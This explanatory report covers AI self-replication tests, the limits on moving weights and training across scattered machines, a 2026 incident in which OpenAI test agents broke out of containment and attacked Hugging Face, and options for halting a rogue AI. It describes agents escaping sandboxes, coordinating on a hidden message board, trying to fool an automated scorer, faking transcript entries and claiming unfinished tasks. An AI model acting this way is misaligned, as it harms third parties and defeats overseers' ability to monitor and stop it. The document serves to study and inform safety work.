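The institute tested seven leading models on RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the groups, and on nine when tested on only the hardest versions. The scoring was generous, because a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. An AI with a 7% chance on each attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

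The models were good at renting cloud computers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed the kind of identity check that banks use. They also struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights and to set up copies that kept running. The tests may have understated what the models could do, since some noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished tasks they never started.

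On 11 of the 20 groups, the success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The UK AI Security Institute still thought models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete many steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each failure might alert somebody.

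These tests are better at showing that a model can't replicate than that it can. A model that fails an essential part probably can't complete the whole process. But the UK AI Security Institute points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without instructions. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to. That is only partly reassuring, because a criminal could tell a model to spread.

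Other researchers have tested the whole process. Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!* describes an early Chinese experiment in which researchers gave two open models control of a computer and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. In one case, a model tried to fix a problem by restarting the computer, which switched the model off. The models didn't have to break into anything, so the experiment tested whether they could find and install their own files, which is the easier part of spreading.

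In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, added the break-in to the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Success rates had risen to these levels within a year, from 6% for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

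However, Claude and GPT installed Qwen, Alibaba's open model, on the new machines instead of copying themselves, because Palisade didn't have their weights. Qwen succeeded less often when it had to copy itself. A version with 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) succeeded in 19% of attempts, and a version with 27 billion succeeded in 33%. The smaller version needs only a single high-end graphics processor.

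In one run, the smaller Qwen spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction, taking a little under an hour per copy. If every copy kept making another at that pace, there would be more than 100 million after a day, but the supply of vulnerable machines with suitable processors would run out long before then.

The researchers had planted security flaws in all the target machines. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also thought sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would make an attacker very easy to notice. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, argued that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down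 a rogue AI.

O'Reilly's objection makes the 81% a poor estimate of the success rate on a well-run network. It is a weaker objection to the trend, because the improvement from 6% was measured on the same kind of poorly defended target. Ladish's conclusion depends on the success rate against good defences, and nobody has published a comparable figure.

### Moving the weights and finding hardware

The size of a model limits how quickly it can copy itself. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte. Sending them would take about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, or just over 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is more typical of a large organisation.

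| Parameters | Weights | Transfer at 100 megabits a second | Transfer at 10 gigabits a second | Hardware to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 9 GB | 12 minutes | 7 seconds | a good laptop |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 36 minutes | 22 seconds | one high-end graphics processor |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 2.7 hours | 98 seconds | two data-centre chips |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 13 minutes | 13 data-centre chips |

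The last column assumes 80 gigabytes of memory per data-centre chip. Developers can store each parameter in half a byte, which halves the figures but makes the model somewhat worse.

Memory is a harder limit than transfer time. An AI could wait a day for its weights to arrive, but a home computer with 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory couldn't run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed. Such a model would have to spread between data centres, which also have much faster connections.

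An AI could also rent the chips. A trillion-parameter model would need two data-centre servers of eight chips each, which is a common size. If each chip cost $2 an hour, the 16 chips would cost $768 a day. A copy would eventually lose its hardware if it earned less than this, but it could use any profit to pay for more copies. The number of copies would grow only as fast as their profits allowed, and would level off when they ran out of customers, victims or chips to rent.

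Renting computers requires an account and sometimes proof of identity, and the models tested in RepliBench did badly at these steps. The UK AI Security Institute expected models to do better as image generation improved. In at least one reported case, an AI agent found an unauthorised source of money. According to Live Science, scientists with links to Alibaba described an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. It is not reported to have copied itself.

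### Copies on television boxes

Small models avoid many of these limits. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models might be only months away from being able to spread across household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. People often leave such devices poorly protected.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes how 15 connected Android television boxes ran a model with 26 billion parameters. Each box cost about $55 and held two of the model's layers. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. At that speed, a model that needed 10,000 tokens to work out its next move would take about seven hours.

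A separate test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open model, completed the full copying cycle and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open model in the test did so. A much smaller model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware but could not complete the cycle.

The test was easier than real spreading because the devices had an entry point that needed no password, and because GLM-5.2 gave its instructions from a separate server, since the devices were too small to run it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, concluded that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

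Zhou and Freeman had described both limits themselves, and called their result an upper bound on success in the real world. They wrote that, for now, models able to spread were too large for the devices. They expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if these kept improving at their historical rate, but called this a rough estimate.

Kurtzer is right that the experiments did not show a model spreading on its own from one television box to the next. They did show separately that cheap devices can run a fairly capable model and that a larger model can manage the installation. A small model able to do both could spread this way, and the history of small models suggests one may arrive fairly soon.

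Zhou and Freeman expect such an AI to double in number over days, while Slammer doubled in seconds. If each copy occupied 15 Android television boxes and the number of copies doubled every three days, the AI would need about 17 doublings, or seven weeks, to grow from one copy to occupying two million devices. Kimwolf, a real botnet (a network of machines that an outsider controls) made up mostly of such boxes, is roughly that size.

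Even then it would have very little computing power. Two million such devices are equivalent to only about 40 specialised AI chips, according to the Russian report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). A network of this size could still do damage by sending spam or flooding websites with traffic, but it would be a very poor place to develop a more intelligent successor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much stronger claim in September, suggesting that within a year AI might use a persistent botnet to take control of "the entire internet", according to Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end*. His company's experiments do not support that timing, but they offer some support for the idea that such a botnet would persist, since a network of independent copies has no single point where somebody could switch it off.

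Household devices may not be the most likely route for an AI to spread. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers' comparison of a model spreading this way to a slow "digital slime mold". They also considered a powerful model that quickly breaks into data centres and a model that scams people for computing credits. Either could gain far more computing power from a few successes than the slower model could from millions of household devices.

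### Why training needs constant exchange

Copies can work separately because none needs to know what the others are doing. Training a single model on many machines is harder because the machines have to keep exchanging results. In pretraining, each chip or group of chips works through a different part of a batch of text and calculates how the model's weights should change to predict that text better. The chips then combine their proposed changes, update the weights and start on the next batch. Without this exchange, each would gradually train a different model.

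In a data centre, the chips exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that took about 235,000 updates to train. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each update would take about eight days to exchange, and all of them about 5,000 years.

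Researchers have found ways for sites to exchange much less data. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In DeepMind's tests, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Sites can also send each change with less precision, using 4 bits per parameter instead of 32. If both savings applied in full to the DeepSeek example, the 5,000 years would shrink to about 15 months.

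Sites can reduce the time lost to the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while they continue to train the rest. But combining their work less often makes training less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one data centre to reach the same performance, although nobody has tested this.

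DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers if the model is large. The company Pluralis Research instead splits the model, so each machine holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. It has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a slightly smaller one on volunteers' machines. Pluralis argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that "no core technical blocker" stands in the way, even though internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre.

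Pluralis has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Epoch AI largely agrees with it. Epoch AI doubts that anyone will gather enough hardware.

### What training over the internet has achieved

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers in different places. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes exchanging results, so communication took up about a sixth of the time. The model scored about as well as a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute, which suggests that training over the internet reduced performance only modestly.

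As of December 2025, the largest pretraining runs over the internet, including INTELLECT-1, had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI calculates that INTELLECT-1's method could train a model eight times as large if the machines compressed their messages further. Because a larger model also needs more data, training it could use about 64 times as much compute. A project called Templar was already training a model with 72 billion parameters on a network with about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data centre.

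Prime Intellect used a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, for INTELLECT-2. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to make the better ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which machines can do separately. The machines don't need the latest weights, because attempts from a version a few steps old are still useful.

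More than 800 machines took part in INTELLECT-2, which used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts at problems used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. The project is the best evidence so far that scattered computers can help to improve a model, particularly since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But its developer, Prime Intellect, later trained a larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

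Training over the internet grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to do so before 2030, because the projects would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware.

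Epoch AI estimates from two earlier projects that today's networks for training AI on scattered machines could grow between 30 and 3,000 times larger. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt AI data centre. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, so the comparison only shows how much people will invest in scattered hardware when they expect to be paid for it.

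These estimates assume that people choose to contribute their machines. An AI could take machines without permission, but it would have to keep them for months of training while their owners tried to get them back. It would also need a vast number of them. Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Matching its electricity use would take about 1.9 million computers at 500 watts each. Matching its useful output would take more, because data-centre chips do more AI work per watt and have much faster connections. The Kimwolf botnet had roughly 1.9 million devices, but they were equivalent to only about 40 AI chips.

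### Training across a company's own data centres

Distance is a much smaller problem for a company that can build its own connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by a large company across several of its own sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

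Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger system of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, with ten gigawatts of power in total and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre between them. Light crosses the network in about 0.024 seconds. Each connection would have to carry six million gigabits a second, about 100 million times the speed of a typical home upload. The sites could then exchange each update in under a quarter of a second, which would add at most five days to a 100-day training run.

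The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Companies would still prefer a single large site if they could get enough electricity for it, because it is simpler to run. But the calculation shows that a leading model doesn't have to be trained at one site. The company that owned the sites would still control the training, because it would know where they all are and could switch them off.

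### Which kinds of network the evidence supports

One reply in the online collection *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* makes a very strong version of the networked claim. It answers the objection that machines need time to learn from experience by describing a hypothetical superintelligence, spread throughout the internet, that learns from billions of sub-agents and passes what each one learns to the others almost instantly. Ordinary internet connections could not carry new weights that fast. At 60 megabits a second, a machine would need about 37 hours to send a full set of weights for a trillion-parameter model.

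AI agents can learn from written notes, which are much smaller than model weights. In a simulation of many generations of copies, Anthropic's researchers let each copy leave notes for its successors about what had worked and what had failed. According to *Anthropic предупреждает*, one small model's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones, without any training. This gives some support to the claim that an intelligence explosion would spread across networked computers, though only for one narrow task, and the notes could help only as far as the model could understand and use them.

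Of the three senses of "networked", the evidence is strongest for reach, since an agent only has to send commands, which are far smaller than a model's weights. In Palisade's tests, models repeatedly took control of other machines this way. There is good evidence that small open models can copy themselves onto weakly protected machines, but little so far that the largest models can copy themselves or that copying works on well-defended networks. Distributed training works well across a company's own data centres, but on scattered machines it has produced only models far behind the best ones.

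Someone who expects an explosion to spread could reply that an AI could break into several data centres, or rent space in them, instead of using television boxes. Data centres have enough memory and fast connections. The AI might also discover better ways to train over slow connections, as human researchers already have. Both possibilities are plausible, and better training methods would weaken any forecast based on present ones.

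Training a better model on other people's machines would be difficult because it would tie up a great deal of valuable hardware for weeks or months. The owners pay for the hardware's electricity and sell time on it, so they have a strong reason to notice unauthorized use. An AI company already has the chips, the fast connections and permission to use them. On present evidence, an intelligence explosion would most likely take place in a few companies' data centres, while AI agents acted on computers all over the world.

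## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation.

The attack shows how far agents can reach across a network and how easily people can stop them. It is much weaker evidence about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to improve AI.

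### From the first warnings to the shutdown

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and use security weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and gave the agents no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, played a smaller part.

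The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied software. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both at around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were exchanging messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

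A week later the agents overloaded the server, and the engineers who investigated found that somebody or something had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

| Date in July | Event |
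|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online |
| 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems |
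| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and starts to contain them |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face system to having administrator access in several groups of its computers. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

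On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack three days later, when its investigators found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

### What the agents were trying to do

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

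Many of these agents had an impossible task. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden code by using one particular weakness in a program, but some of the weaknesses could not lead to the code. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the codes instead. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and METR thinks this was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

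OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for the answers, but the two motives overlapped. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts, and 66 showed a broader interest in getting credentials or computing infrastructure. This last interest is more worrying, because credentials and infrastructure are useful for almost any goal.

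The agents did not put their own survival first, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing because the results would help the others. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

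### Reach without copying

The attack is strong evidence that agents can act on other people's computers. The agents found real weaknesses in the systems of Hugging Face, a working company, shared them and divided up the work. In Palisade's self-copying tests, by contrast, the targets had been deliberately weakened.

OpenAI's report contains no sign that the agents copied any model's weights to an outside machine. They installed a small program at Hugging Face that fetched instructions and sent back results, while the models kept running at OpenAI. The affected machines therefore depended on outside instructions, like those infected with Conficker.

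OpenAI had also launched every agent on the message board, so the group didn't grow by copying itself as a worm does. Many agents joined on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI had started new batches. Techniques spread much faster. After one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

The agents developed better tools, and later agents learned from the notes of earlier ones, but neither investigation describes agents retraining themselves or building a successor. OpenAI's training had encouraged the behaviour seen in the attack. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but found a way to copy it instead, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI also found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as one training run went on.

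That case shows how training can strengthen a habit that nobody wants. It was not recursive self-improvement, because people had set up the training and could change it. If AI systems did more of the training of their successors, people might have fewer chances to notice such habits.

### Switching the agents off

OpenAI could stop the agents because they ran on its computers. Its staff began shutting down the active ExploitGym tests less than six hours after the alert on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model. Four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

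The events of 12 July also suggest that a shutdown works. At about 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that morning, and the attack became much weaker. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs, but it doesn't know which.

Keys and code that the agents had left behind remained after the agents were stopped. On 19 July, agents that used a different model found them and regained administrator access to the software server. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

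That day agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to prevent a shutdown, but agents with this kind of access might be able to make one harder.

People also need reliable records to know when to stop an agent. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. These were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, and METR saw no attempt to deceive people in this way. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organisations mean different records.

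### How long it took to notice

OpenAI contained its agents nine days after they broke into Hugging Face and 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the software server. Other incidents in 2026 also took weeks or months to become known.

| Incident | Access began | Came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | at Hugging Face by 13 July, at OpenAI on 20 July |
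| Anthropic's models at three organisations | April | end of July |
| Australia's Medicare portal | June | August |

The dates are not fully comparable, because a company can know about a breach before it tells the public. Like the Hugging Face breach, the Anthropic breaches happened during security tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* explains that in some of the year's incidents, a configuration mistake left the models with internet access while their instructions said they were in a simulation. An agent in that position may break into a real company without intending to escape.

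*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left their test environments and reached outside organisations. It also reports a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. At that rate, there would be a 92% chance of at least one such action in 30 independent runs. The true rate will vary a lot with the model, the task and the safeguards.

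The problem persisted into October, when the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. They had to obtain the official answers to problems that did not exist in Epoch AI's mathematics test. Andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes how about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on 20 October, looking for administrator credentials and test records.

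When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, some agents realised it was a copy and returned to the real one. Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel for agents to write to its staff, which received 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Hugging Face and Epoch AI both detected agents that somebody else was running. An organisation in that position can close its own systems, but it can't switch off the model. For that, it has to find out who is running the agents and get that operator to act. In Hugging Face's case, this took another week after it had cut off the attackers.

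### Uncontrolled spread or poor containment

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, described the attack in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence as "a major warning shot" that might be the last. There is good reason for alarm, because the agents built a large organisation that nobody had asked for, and most of those that learned of the attack joined it. OpenAI also expects criminals to use similar groups of agents soon, and more skilfully.

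Others see mainly a failure of containment. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* treats Hugging Face as a shortcut that agents used to cheat on a badly contained test. OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. In OpenAI's early experiments, the agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that come with its public products.

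OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood. An alert is also not enough on its own, as the decision to let the test continue on 27 June showed. OpenAI's new rules address this more directly by requiring staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

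The word "outlier" is harder to defend, because agents at OpenAI had been getting around restrictions since May and agents from other companies did similar things in other tests. The exact combination of causes may have been rare, but it is not rare for agents to persist at impossible tasks. Containment also failed in October, although in that case Trajectory Labs was deliberately studying how agents respond to impossible tasks.

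However, the models stayed on OpenAI's computers in July, so there was no "uncontrolled spread". The attack also depended on OpenAI continuing to run the models. The evidence better fits a failure of containment and monitoring, though more capable agents could make such a failure much more dangerous.

METR's investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to answer both questions after such incidents, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts.

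Slow detection would be far more serious with an AI that could copy itself. Suppose a single copy doubled every three days, with enough hardware available. After nine days, the time between the break-in and OpenAI's response, there would be eight copies. After 55 days there would be more than 300,000, and the company that trained the model could not switch them off from its own data centre.

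## Ways to halt an intelligence explosion and their limits

The obvious way to halt an intelligence explosion is to switch off the computers it runs on. That works if somebody notices the danger in time, knows where the AI system is running, has the authority to stop it and accepts the consequences of doing so. OpenAI met all these conditions when it shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, although the company took nine days to discover what they had done.

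If an explosion took place inside one company's data centres, the system would be fairly easy to find, because the company and the firms that rent computers to it know which machines its models use. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, so shutting down one centre would not stop them. But the company's managers have the authority to stop the models on all those machines, and they can make a halt less disruptive by stopping research while still serving customers.

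Noticing an intelligence explosion in time to halt it would be harder. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic to estimate how much its progress had sped up, and the estimate still had a wide margin of error. Companies also have many warnings to sort through. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused harm. Any delay matters more as progress speeds up. If AI made a year's worth of advances in four weeks, a nine-day delay would allow almost four months' worth.

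Copies scattered over the internet would be much harder to switch off. They might run on machines with thousands of owners in dozens of countries, and nobody has authority over all of them. People might not even agree on whom to stop. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then took drastic action, ordinary people might not know whether the AI or the government was the problem. Officials could be confused too. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was behind it.

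### Technical options against scattered copies

In a 2025 paper for RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer examined three extreme measures. He assumed an AI that had spread around the world or was about to, could survive without human maintenance, and posed an imminent threat to large numbers of people and to the US government. He considered only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He therefore excluded cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better if people knew where the AI was. Because of these assumptions, his conclusions have little bearing on an AI that is still on its developer's servers.

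The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to wreck the hardware that the AI depends on. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates a sudden voltage in wires and other conductors. At the pulse's maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could be enough to destroy small electronic components.

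Buildings weaken the pulse, however. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

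The pulses could destroy power grids, leaving people without the electricity and communications they would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable and says nobody could know how well it would work without trying it.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Networks constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and if the largest backbone providers all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably based outside the United States, and nearly all would have to act together.

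The United States has more influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of those organisations are headquartered in US territory. If the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, once copies of their records stored elsewhere had expired. Vermeer thinks this is the more practical way to disrupt the internet, but an AI could get around it by using numerical addresses directly.

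Engineers could also disconnect cables. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 most important exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by satellite and over private connections.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise the search without the internet. Some sites had the same problem when they disconnected to escape the Morris worm.

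Even a partial shutdown could make it much harder for an AI to copy itself or train a successor. An agent could keep sending commands to distant machines over a slow satellite link, but copying a large model's weights or training one on scattered machines requires moving far more data. Cutting the fastest connections might therefore keep the copies from building a more capable system, even if it didn't stop an attack already under way.

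Vermeer's last option is to use specialised software against the AI. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines and use up their computing power on useless calculations. It would have to keep changing itself to survive the AI's countermeasures. Its makers might want a built-in way to turn it off afterwards, but the rogue AI could find and use that too.

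The other version, "hunter/killer AI", would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could steal. The hunter/killer AI would also not have to wait for owners to clean their own computers, which many never did after Conficker. The main difficulty is controlling it, because the restrictions that make it safe might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

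Vermeer considers this kind of software more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools probably could not reliably stop an AI that had already spread worldwide, and that governments should therefore plan a joint response in advance and do everything they can to prevent such a crisis.

Much of this pessimism follows from his assumption that the AI would be extremely capable. For example, it would have to find its own routes through a broken network and outwit software designed to destroy it. The self-copying models that researchers tested in 2026 were far weaker, so patching or disconnecting the vulnerable machines would probably have stopped them.

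### Controls on research inside a company

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out ways to control an explosion at its source. It was written by more than 20 researchers, with Alan Chan as lead author. According to Stan (2026), in *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion*, his co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. Their support shows that senior people at the leading companies take the danger seriously, but it does not commit those companies to anything.

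Chan and his co-authors want auditors to work inside the leading companies. The companies would also have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they spend their research budgets and whether AI makes important research decisions. These measures would help outsiders notice an explosion. But an auditor who can only observe and report depends on somebody else to act, and in June OpenAI's own staff let their security test continue despite an alert.

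A speed limit on how much a company's models could improve in a given period would require a reliable measure of improvement. If the limit were 30 points a year on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the pace METR estimated, METR could not have told whether Anthropic was breaking it. Even after months of study, METR's confidence interval ran from about 23 to 42 points. Gibbs also quotes Christiano's warning that models can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a dangerous model might appear to be within the limit.

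The paper also recommends doing AI research in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection. Isolation would make it harder for agents to reach other people's computers or copy themselves, but it would not slow the research much if the chips and data were already inside. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still become too capable for people to control.

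Another proposal is to monitor the riskiest experiments and build in the ability to shut them down. A company that already knows which experiments to stop, and who can give the order, will act faster than one that has to decide during an emergency. The paper also calls for safety requirements that companies must meet before continuing development, and for international agreements that let countries slow down without fear of falling behind. It recommends developing ways to check compliance before anyone needs such an agreement.

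The researchers, quoted by Olson, stress preparation because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". If AI makes a year's progress in a few weeks, it could change several times while a legislature debates a single law. Oversight could also become harder as the explosion continues. According to BetaKit, Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

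According to Olson, the paper also says that an explosion is far from certain, since a lack of computing power, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent one. The warning is a good reason to prepare before anyone is sure, but it does not show that people could not stop an explosion once it began.

### The argument from competition

All these controls depend on people being willing to use them, and Vinge doubted that they would be. In his 1993 essay, he argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He thought advances in automation give such large economic and military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

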